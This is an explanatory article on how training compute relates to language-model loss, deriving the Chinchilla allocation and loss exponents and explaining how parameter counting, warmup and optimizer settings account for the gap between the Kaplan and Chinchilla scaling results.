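# How stable are the exponents that relate training compute to language-model loss?

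## What is a scaling exponent, and which one is meant?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, in a phase called pretraining. A program repeatedly compares the network's prediction of the next piece of text with the actual text, and adjusts the network to improve the prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the average error falls roughly as a power law as computation increases, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same proportion. Such relations are called neural scaling laws. The scaling exponent is the power in such a law, and it determines how steeply the error falls.

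Developers care about the scaling exponent because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they fit the scaling law to small runs and extrapolate. Forecasters use it to estimate how good a model a given supply of chips could train. Both assume that an exponent measured in one setting also holds for different text, a different network design, a different laboratory, or a compute budget a thousand times larger. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because they use "scaling exponent" for several different quantities.

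### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. The loss $L$ is the average over text that the model has not trained on. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the study's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

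Three quantities measure scale. The parameters, $N$ in number, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. $D$ is the number of tokens in training. Training compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The three are tied together. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

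$$C \approx 6ND$$

The approximation is close to a full operation count. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by this approximation.

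### The law and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues described the final loss of their training runs with a formula that has since become the standard one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, because even an ideal predictor cannot predict a writer's next word with certainty. The second term is the loss added by finite model size, since a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters still does worse than the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added by finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Scaling can remove only the reducible loss, $L - E$.

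The split into three parts follows from a standard decomposition of prediction error, but the power-law shape of the two penalties does not. Hoffmann and colleagues motivated that shape by analogy with simpler settings, where theory suggests powers of about one half. They then estimated the powers from data, and both were well below one half.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated the constants from data that they reconstructed from a published figure, and obtained

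$$E = 1.817,\quad A = 482,\quad B = 2085,\quad \alpha = 0.348,\quad \beta = 0.366.$$

These values are better for computation, but the original ones (1.69, 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28) are still in use. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) quotes an allocation exponent of about 0.45, which follows from the original fit, whereas the refitted constants give 0.51.

### Deriving the two compute exponents

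Suppose a developer has a fixed budget $C$ and must split it between a larger model and more text. Since $D = C/6N$, choosing $N$ settles $D$ too, and the loss becomes a function of $N$ alone:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Plotted against $N$, this is a valley, which the literature calls an IsoFLOP curve. A model that is too small pays heavily through the second term, and one that is too large has seen too little text and pays through the third. The bottom of the valley is the compute-optimal model. To find it, set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero and multiply through by $N$:

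$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$$

At the optimum, in other words, a one per cent increase in parameters and a one per cent increase in tokens lower the loss by the same amount. Putting $D = C/6N$ back in and solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

This $a$ is the allocation exponent. The best model size grows as compute to the power $a$, and the best token count grows as compute to the power $1-a = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

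The loss exponent takes one more substitution. With $N$ growing as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, the size penalty $A N^{-\alpha}$ shrinks as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With $D$ growing as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, the data penalty shrinks at exactly the same power. The two therefore add up to a single power law in compute:

$$L_{\text{opt}} - E = K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

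where $K$ is a constant built from the other constants. The refitted values give $a = 0.366/0.714 \approx 0.51$ and $\gamma = 0.127/0.714 \approx 0.178$. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, carry out the same derivation and report 0.178 for the refitted constants and 0.155 for the original ones.

A $\gamma$ of 0.178 means that ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.178} \approx 0.66$, a fall of about a third. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The table applies the formulas to five budgets. The last two rows are extrapolations, because their budgets are far above $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the largest at which Hoffmann and colleagues measured IsoFLOP curves.

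| Compute (FLOP) | Best $N$ | Best $D$ | Reducible loss | Total loss | Total-loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 0.736 | 2.553 | 0.051 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.488 | 2.306 | 0.038 |
| $10^{22}$ | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.324 | 2.141 | 0.027 |
| $10^{23}$ | 29 billion | 566 billion | 0.215 | 2.032 | 0.019 |
| $10^{24}$ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.013 |

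### Three numbers that writers confuse

The last column of the table holds the quantity that causes the most trouble. Many papers plot the total loss, with $E$ still in it, against compute on logarithmic axes and report the slope. Differentiating $L = E + KC^{-\gamma}$ shows how that slope relates to the loss exponent:

$$-\frac{d\log L}{d\log C} = \gamma\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

At $10^{20}$ FLOP the reducible part is 29 per cent of the total loss, so the slope of the total-loss curve is 0.051 although $\gamma$ is 0.178. At $10^{24}$ FLOP the reducible part is 7 per cent and the slope is 0.013. The curve of total loss flattens even though $\gamma$ is constant, so the flattening is not evidence that scaling has started to fail.

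In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted their compute law without an $E$ and reported an exponent of 0.050, well below 0.178. Pearce and Song show that much of the gap arises because the two exponents are defined differently and because of how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

The estimate of $\gamma$ also depends heavily on the estimate of $E$. A power law drawn through only the first and last total losses in the table, 2.553 and 1.960, has an exponent of 0.029 if the floor $E$ is 0, 0.052 if it is 1, and 0.178 if it is 1.817. An exponent reported without its $E$ is therefore hard to compare with others.

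The allocation exponent $a$ describes how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, rather than how much the budget reduces the loss. It depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1 or both 0.5, $a$ would be 0.5, meaning that model size and data should grow in step, but $\gamma$ would be 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Most of the published debate concerns $a$, partly because experimenters can estimate it from the minima of the IsoFLOP curves without knowing $E$. The optimal tokens-per-parameter ratio is related to $a$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio changes with compute as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so it stays nearly constant when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. In the table it falls from about 23 to 18 over a ten-thousandfold increase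 in compute.

The two exponents are linked in one respect, because $\gamma$ describes the loss only if the developer splits the compute budget well between model size and training text. Under the refitted law, a developer who let model size grow as $C^{0.73}$, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, would train the model on too little text. The data penalty would eventually dominate, and the reducible loss would then fall only as $C^{-0.099}$.

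### Exponents and coefficients

The exponents $a$ and $\gamma$ do not depend on the coefficients $A$ and $B$, which set the level of the curve but not its steepness. Hoffmann and colleagues, and also Pearce and Song, use "coefficient" for the powers as well, which makes their papers easy to misread on this point. The values of the coefficients are partly a matter of convention. For example, measuring loss in bits instead of nats multiplies $E$, $A$ and $B$ by 1.44 but does not change $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Kaplan and colleagues note that the corresponding constants in their own laws depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer and so have no fundamental meaning.

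On a plot of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. Two hypothetical improvements to a training method change this line in different ways. The first lowers the coefficient $K$ by 15 per cent, which moves the line down slightly without changing its slope. The second raises $\gamma$ from 0.178 to 0.22 but starts from a higher loss, so its line is steeper and crosses the old one at $10^{21}$ FLOP. The compute multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs.

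| Compute (FLOP) | Old method: reducible loss | Parallel line: reducible loss | Parallel line: multiplier | Crossing line: reducible loss | Crossing line: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.736 | 0.626 | 2.5 | 0.810 | 0.6 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.488 | 0.415 | 2.5 | 0.488 | 1.0 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.324 | 0.275 | 2.5 | 0.294 | 1.7 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.215 | 0.183 | 2.5 | 0.177 | 2.9 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.143 | 0.121 | 2.5 | 0.107 | 5.0 |

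An experimenter with $10^{20}$ FLOP would keep the first idea and discard the second. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the second gives twice the gain of the first, and its advantage keeps growing with compute. A change in the coefficient saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while a better exponent saves a larger fraction as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of compute instead of a single number. It also points out that correcting a bad split between parameters and data yields a gain that grows with scale, even though neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ changes. Lines that diverge suggest a new exponent, but an analyst has to rule out poor allocation first.

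Coefficients can matter a lot in practice even when exponents agree. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which predict text left to right, with diffusion models, which recover text from a corrupted version. The best model size and token count grow with compute at similar rates in both families, but the diffusion models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and with correspondingly smaller networks.

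### What "stable" would mean

Liu and Gore (2026) make the strongest claim of stability in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They propose that current language models form a class with fixed exponents, in which changes to the data or the architecture affect only the coefficients. They put both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at one third, which makes $\gamma$ one sixth, or 0.167, close to the refitted 0.178. This is a position paper, and Liu and Gore say the hypothesis needs more verification, but it makes clear what a believer in stable exponents has to defend, which is that $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stay the same whatever the text, the architecture and the laboratory.

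An exponent could be the same across laboratories and still change with compute. If every laboratory found 0.178 at $10^{21}$ FLOP and 0.12 at $10^{25}$, they would agree with each other, but their extrapolations from the smaller budget to the larger one would all be wrong. The formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, argue that real training runs are too small for that assumption to hold, and that the allocation exponent changes with the budget. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

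There is some direct evidence of bending. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained transformers of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A single power law fitted their baseline losses with an exponent of 0.074 and a floor of 1.05. A sum of two power laws fitted better, with exponents of 0.191 and 0.027 and a floor of 0.11. The steeper term fades first, so on this reading returns to compute diminish faster than any single exponent would suggest. But two extra free parameters nearly always improve a fit, and the large change in the floor is a reason not to take either set of numbers as the true one.

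A good fit to existing runs is weak evidence that an exponent is stable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) illustrates this with Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The standard formula describes the losses well when fitted to all the runs, but if it is fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

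A difference between exponents matters more as the increase in compute grows. Over a tenfold increase, the original $\gamma$ of 0.155 and the refitted 0.178 are hard to tell apart, because the reducible loss falls by 30 per cent under the first and 34 per cent under the second. Over a millionfold increase, 12 per cent of the reducible loss remains under the first and 9 per cent under the second, and a developer on the shallower curve would need about eight times as much compute to reach the same loss.

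## Why did the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies disagree?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put this exponent at about 0.50. Under the 2020 result, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 result, both should grow 3.2 times. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's training budget of $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the 2020 formula gives a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on about 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

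Developers acted on the Kaplan estimate. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Both groups trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, to predict the next token. Most of the difference between their exponents comes from how the Kaplan group counted parameters and set up its small runs. If the difference had come from the text or the details of the network, it would be strong evidence against a stable exponent.

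### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run updated the network 250,000 times, using a batch of 524,288 tokens each time, for a total of 131 billion tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 updates (the warmup) and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

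Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their parameter counts. An embedding matrix stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up each input token there. A final layer, the head, computes a score for every possible next token. The head is as large as the embedding matrix, and many models use the same matrix for both. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings because, without them, models of different depths fell on a single curve of loss against size. But they also used this reduced $N$ to estimate compute as $6ND$. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, whereas the head performs arithmetic on every token, which their estimate omits.

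To find the best model size, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) overlaid the loss curves of all their runs and picked the model with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. On that plot, the best size grows as compute to the power 0.88. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) took this exponent from the 2020 paper's graph for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The better-known exponent, 0.73, is an adjusted value.

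The adjustment concerns the batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens add little. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the critical size from the loss $L$, and from it the least compute that could have reached the same loss with small batches:

$$B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2 \times 10^{8}}{L^{1/0.21}}, \qquad C_{\min} = \frac{C}{1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}}$$

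At a loss of 6 nats, the critical batch size is about 39,000 tokens, far below the 524,288 tokens used per batch, and $C_{\min}$ is one fourteenth of the compute spent. At a loss of 3 nats, the critical batch size is about 1.1 million tokens, and $C_{\min}$ is two thirds of the compute spent. The adjustment therefore reduces the compute figure for small, high-loss models by a far larger factor than for large ones. The same growth in model size then spans a wider range of compute, which lowers the exponent relating model size to compute from 0.88 to 0.73.

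It also explains why the 2020 paper has two loss exponents. The total loss falls with an exponent of 0.057 when measured against the compute the runs actually used, at a fixed batch size. The exponent is 0.050 when measured against $C_{\min}$, and Kaplan and colleagues recommended this one for predictions. Neither fit includes an irreducible-loss term.

Kaplan et al. had some reason for confidence in their measured exponents, 0.73 for allocation and 0.050 for loss. From a separate formula for loss as a function of model size and number of updates, they derived similar values of 0.71 and 0.054. But that formula came from the same set of experiments, so the agreement could not rule out an error common to all of them.

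Kaplan and colleagues also found a contradiction in their laws. If the amount of text grows only as $C^{0.27}$, the best loss attainable with that much text falls as roughly $C^{-0.03}$, more slowly than the $C^{-0.050}$ they predicted for the loss itself. The two curves cross at about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, beyond which the predicted loss is lower than the best attainable with that much text. They estimated the crossing to within a factor of ten in either direction and thought their laws would break down there or earlier. Gopher's developers used $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train it the following year.

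### What Hoffmann and colleagues changed

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of MassiveText, a mixture of web pages, books, news and code. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. They counted all parameters and operations, including those of the embeddings and the head. They also trained each model in several runs of different lengths, and timed the learning-rate decay to finish at about the end of each run.

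Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each amount of compute across all training curves gave 0.50. Locating the minima of IsoFLOP curves at nine compute budgets gave 0.49. Fitting the full formula for $L(N,D)$ gave 0.46, though Besiroglu and colleagues later found that fit to be faulty. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets and found 0.50 for C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 for GitHub code.

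Two direct tests supported the Chinchilla study's recommendation. The first compared two models, each trained with $10^{21}$ FLOP. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan's 2020 law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size that the Chinchilla study recommends. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The second test compared Chinchilla with Gopher. Chinchilla had the same compute budget but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text, and it predicted every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts, better than Gopher did.

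The small test is the cleaner of the two because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that computes the updates) and stored its parameters at higher precision. Both changes lowered the loss in side experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a model with four times as much training text is more likely to have seen some of the test text. Still, the comparisons leave little doubt that the 2020 advice produced models that were too large, though they do not show where the 2020 measurement went wrong.

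Hoffmann and colleagues proposed that the learning-rate schedule was the main cause of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues read losses from the middle of runs whose learning rate was set to decay over about 130 billion tokens. A model stopped after 5 billion tokens has had almost none of that decay, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. The 2020 curves therefore understate how well a short run can do. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that performance clearly suffers when the planned length exceeds the actual one by more than 25 per cent, but they did not show that this changes the allocation exponent.

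Versions of this explanation still appear. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the error to extrapolating from early training instead of from converged runs. That cannot be quite right, because both studies find that compute-optimal runs stop well before convergence, though they differ over how early to stop.

### Correcting the 2020 set-up one step at a time

Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by reproducing the 2020 experiment and removing its unusual features one by one. They trained over 900 runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. OpenWebText2 resembles the Reddit-based text of the 2020 study, and RefinedWeb resembles the general web text that made up about half of Hoffmann and colleagues' mixture. For each of twelve compute budgets, from $1.25 \times 10^{16}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, they found the minimum of the IsoFLOP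 curve, then fitted a power law through the minima.

Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup. The final column gives the range of the best tokens-per-parameter ratio across the compute budgets.

| Set-up | Allocation exponent, RefinedWeb | Allocation exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
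|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the head | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The starting values are near the raw 0.88 rather than the adjusted 0.73, as expected, because this first set-up uses the fixed batch size and doesn't adjust for it.

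Counting the head's parameters lowers the RefinedWeb exponent from 0.835 to 0.706. Leaving them out had cut the smallest model's parameter count by 94 per cent, from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, but the largest model's by only 8 per cent. Compute, estimated as $6ND$, fell in the same proportions. On a logarithmic plot of best model size against compute, the omission therefore moves the small models left and down by equal distances and leaves the large ones nearly in place. This adds the same length to the line's rise and run, which brings any slope below one closer to one.

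The 2020 study's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, which was too long for small models. A model of 5 million parameters that trains on 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 100 million tokens, so it would finish with its learning rate at a fifteenth of the intended peak. To benefit from the full learning rate, a small model has to train for far longer than would otherwise be best. This shifts the optimum at low budgets towards fewer parameters and more tokens but leaves it unchanged at high budgets, so the line relating optimal model size to compute steepens. Porian and colleagues point out that the problem is visible in the 2020 paper's graph, where the best number of updates for many budgets is close to or below 3,000. When they set the warmup's length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count, the exponent fell to 0.602.

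Porian and colleagues next tested learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the cause. In the rebuilt experiment, the best training length never exceeded 10 billion tokens. By that point, a cosine schedule spanning 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent, so the 2020-style runs had practically no decay. Porian and colleagues then gave every combination of model and budget its own complete decay. This doubled the compute the experiment needed, but the exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571, probably because all the models at a given budget had been missing the decay to a similar degree. Restoring it lowers the whole IsoFLOP curve but has little effect on where the minimum lies.

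The last correction was to the optimizer settings. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the 5-million-parameter model trains on its 100 million tokens in about 200 updates, which is too few. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated the trends to larger ones. The smallest model then used batches of about 41,000 tokens, which gave it about 2,500 updates, and the largest used batches of 1.3 million tokens. Small batches also required a change to $\beta_2$, which controls how many past updates the optimizer averages over when it estimates the size of its error signal. The usual value averages over too few when each batch is small and noisy. With these settings and no learning-rate decay, the exponent was 0.497, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.49 to 0.50. The 2022 result can therefore be reproduced without decay,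 which is stronger evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation than the small shift in the previous row.

The sizes of the individual steps depend partly on the order in which Porian and colleagues made them. In a further experiment, they kept the tuned optimizer but went back to the long warmup and the compute count that omits the model's head. They obtained an exponent of 0.717, close to the adjusted 0.73, so tuning the batch size directly has much the same effect as the 2020 paper's after-the-fact adjustment. The difference between the published 0.73 and 0.50 therefore comes mainly from the omitted head and the long warmup.

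The choice of training text made much less difference than any of these corrections. The exponents for the two datasets differ by at most 0.03 at every stage, while the corrections together move the exponent by 0.34. Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP estimates for three kinds of text also lie within 0.04 of one another. However, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has argued that data quality accounts for part of the gap between the two studies. On this evidence, a difference of 0.1 between two laboratories' allocation exponents is more likely to reflect their methods than their data.

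That conclusion applies most securely to small experiments. All the errors that Porian and colleagues identified shrink with scale: the head becomes a negligible part of the network, a fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer settings. The same choices would have caused smaller errors in a law fitted to billion-parameter models. The highest budget in their grid was also only about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's. Their extrapolation across that gap predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. But Hoffmann and colleagues chose Chinchilla's size from their own fitted laws, which gave anything from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and did not train other sizes at that budget to locate the minimum. The extrapolation therefore shows that two sets of small experiments agree, but is weaker evidence of where the true optimum lies at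 $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

The exponent relating the best model size to compute may be lower than 0.50 at large compute budgets. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their compute range, the slopes differed, and the best model size grew more slowly with compute in the largest third. An exponent of 0.50 may therefore be an average over a slightly curved relationship.

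### How leaving out the embeddings bends the curve

Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis by algebra. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law was exactly true, then worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if their study had differed only in how it counted parameters and in its use of small models.

The argument depends on how a transformer grows. With $l$ layers of width $d$, it has about $12\,l\,d^2$ parameters outside the embeddings. Designers usually increase depth and width together, so $l$ is proportional to $d$ and this number grows as $d^3$. The embedding matrix has one row of length $d$ for each token in the vocabulary, so it grows only as $d$. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of everything else:

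$$N_{\text{total}} = N + \omega N^{1/3}$$

Here $N$ excludes embedding parameters, as in the 2020 study. Pearce and Song fitted $\omega = 47{,}491$ to the model shapes that Hoffmann and colleagues list. When they fitted the power as well, they got 0.34, close to one third. With this $\omega$, embeddings make up half the network's parameters when $N$ is about 10 million.

Putting the relation into the standard law gives the loss in terms of the 2020 quantities:

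$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N + \omega N^{1/3}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{C}{6N}$$

where $C$ now leaves out the embeddings too. Minimising this loss at a fixed $C$ no longer gives a power law. For very large models the $\omega$ term is negligible and the allocation exponent is $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 0.51, as before. For very small models nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows as $N^{1/3}$ and the size penalty falls as $N^{-\alpha/3}$. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha/3$ in the usual formula gives

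$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha/3 + \beta} = \frac{0.366}{0.116 + 0.366} \approx 0.76$$

In between, the local exponent is higher still, because embeddings' share of the parameters changes fastest there. The table shows values calculated from Pearce and Song's equations with the refitted constants. The last column is the local slope of total loss against compute, which matters for the loss exponent discussed below.

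| $N$, without embeddings | Embeddings as share of total | Local allocation exponent | Local total-loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 | 0.070 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 | 0.064 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 | 0.069 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 | 0.078 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 | 0.071 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 | 0.048 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 | 0.026 |

A straight line fitted to such a curve has an exponent that depends on the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a line through the best model at each compute budget. The 2020 study covered about the same range of sizes. The exponent of the fitted line was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. A law whose true exponent is about one half can therefore give a fitted exponent close to the 2020 study's.

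Most of that simulated range lies far below Hoffmann and colleagues' smallest models, which had tens of millions of parameters, so the calculation assumes that their law holds for networks thousands of times smaller. To check this, Pearce and Song trained five models on a collection of books, each with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, embeddings included. They found an allocation exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Five models that span less than a factor of six in size are a weak basis for any exponent, but the comparison is between two ways of counting parameters in the same runs, so a fault in the training would affect both results.

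They also varied the learning rate on these models, with all parameters counted. The exponent was 0.58 when every model size used the same rate and 0.49 when each size used its best rate. With the best rates and one full cosine decay per model, which is how they characterise the 2020 procedure, the exponent was 0.46. With six runs of different lengths per model, each with its own decay, as in 2022, it was 0.49. If Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation were right, switching from one run to several would have lowered the exponent, but the exponent rose slightly. Both groups of critics therefore find that decay has little effect on the exponent and that tuning the learning rate has more.

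The two studies agree less on how much of the gap the parameter count explains. Pearce and Song get from 0.51 to the 2020 value, or past it, without mentioning warmup. Porian and colleagues find that the count moves the exponent by 0.13 and warmup by another 0.10. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song's simulation includes models that are almost entirely embeddings, whereas Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 0.33 million parameters outside the head. Pearce and Song also aim to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start from the raw 0.88. Even so, the simulation attributes none of the gap to warmup, which did affect the 2020 runs. The direction of each error is well established, but it remains unclear exactly how much each contributed to the original 0.73.

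### The loss exponent

The two studies also differ over how fast loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 at a fixed batch size, while Hoffmann and colleagues' law implies 0.155 with its original constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. Taken at face value, Hoffmann and colleagues' law has loss falling about three times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as Kaplan and colleagues reported.

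Much of the gap arises because the 2020 exponent is a total-loss slope and not a $\gamma$. Under the refitted law, at $10^{19}$ FLOP the reducible loss is 1.11 nats and the total is 2.93, so the reducible part is 38 per cent of the total:

$$0.178 \times \frac{1.11}{2.93} \approx 0.068$$

At Chinchilla's $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP the reducible loss is only 0.157 nats out of 1.974:

$$0.178 \times \frac{0.157}{1.974} \approx 0.014$$

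A forecaster who treated the exponent of 0.057 as constant and applied it at Chinchilla's scale would expect the total loss to fall four times as fast as it does.

The missing $E$ explains only part of the disagreement. Under the refitted law, the slope rises as the budget falls, reaching 0.121 at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Over a wide range of small models, the curve should therefore bend visibly and have an average slope well above 0.057. Yet Kaplan and colleagues saw a nearly straight line across many orders of magnitude.

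The incomplete count of compute is the missing part of the explanation. Leaving out the embeddings makes the smallest models appear to use far less compute than they do, which stretches the low end of the compute axis and flattens the curve there. In the last column of the table above, the local slope stays between about 0.06 and 0.08 as $N$ goes from a thousand to a hundred million, because this flattening almost cancels the steepening caused by the irreducible loss. The slope drops only above that range. Pearce and Song fitted the 2020 form, without $E$, to their simulated curves and got 0.069 from the refitted constants and 0.066 from the original ones. These values are still about a sixth to a fifth above 0.057, but most of the threefold gap is gone. They suggest that the good fit at small scale may be why the 2020 group chose a form with no irreducible loss.

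Porian and colleagues saw a similar cancellation in real runs. Their reproduction of the 2020 set-up overestimates the attainable loss, because of the long warmup and large batches, and underestimates compute, because the count leaves out the head. Its curve of lowest loss against compute nearly coincided with the curve from the fully corrected experiment, although the allocation exponent was 0.835 in the reproduction and 0.497 in the corrected experiment. A smooth and plausible loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the experiment behind it was sound.

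### A gap that remains

Even after the corrections, estimates of the loss exponent still disagree. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to their tuned runs, which reproduce the 2022 allocation exponent almost exactly. They found a loss exponent of about 0.1, which is twice the 2020 figure but well below 0.155 or 0.178. When compute increases a thousandfold, half of the reducible loss remains if the exponent is 0.1, compared with 29 per cent if it is 0.178.

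The two results are compatible because the allocation exponent depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The reconciliation of the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies mostly concerns how to divide compute between model size and training data, and it provides much less support for any particular rate at which loss falls as compute increases.

Learning-rate decay may be part of the reason. Decay hardly affected the allocation, but Porian and colleagues found that its benefit to the loss grew with compute and that it seemed to make the loss fall faster. Their tuned runs had no decay, so their loss exponent may be too low for models trained with decay, as is normal. They also used different text and a different tokenizer from Hoffmann and colleagues.

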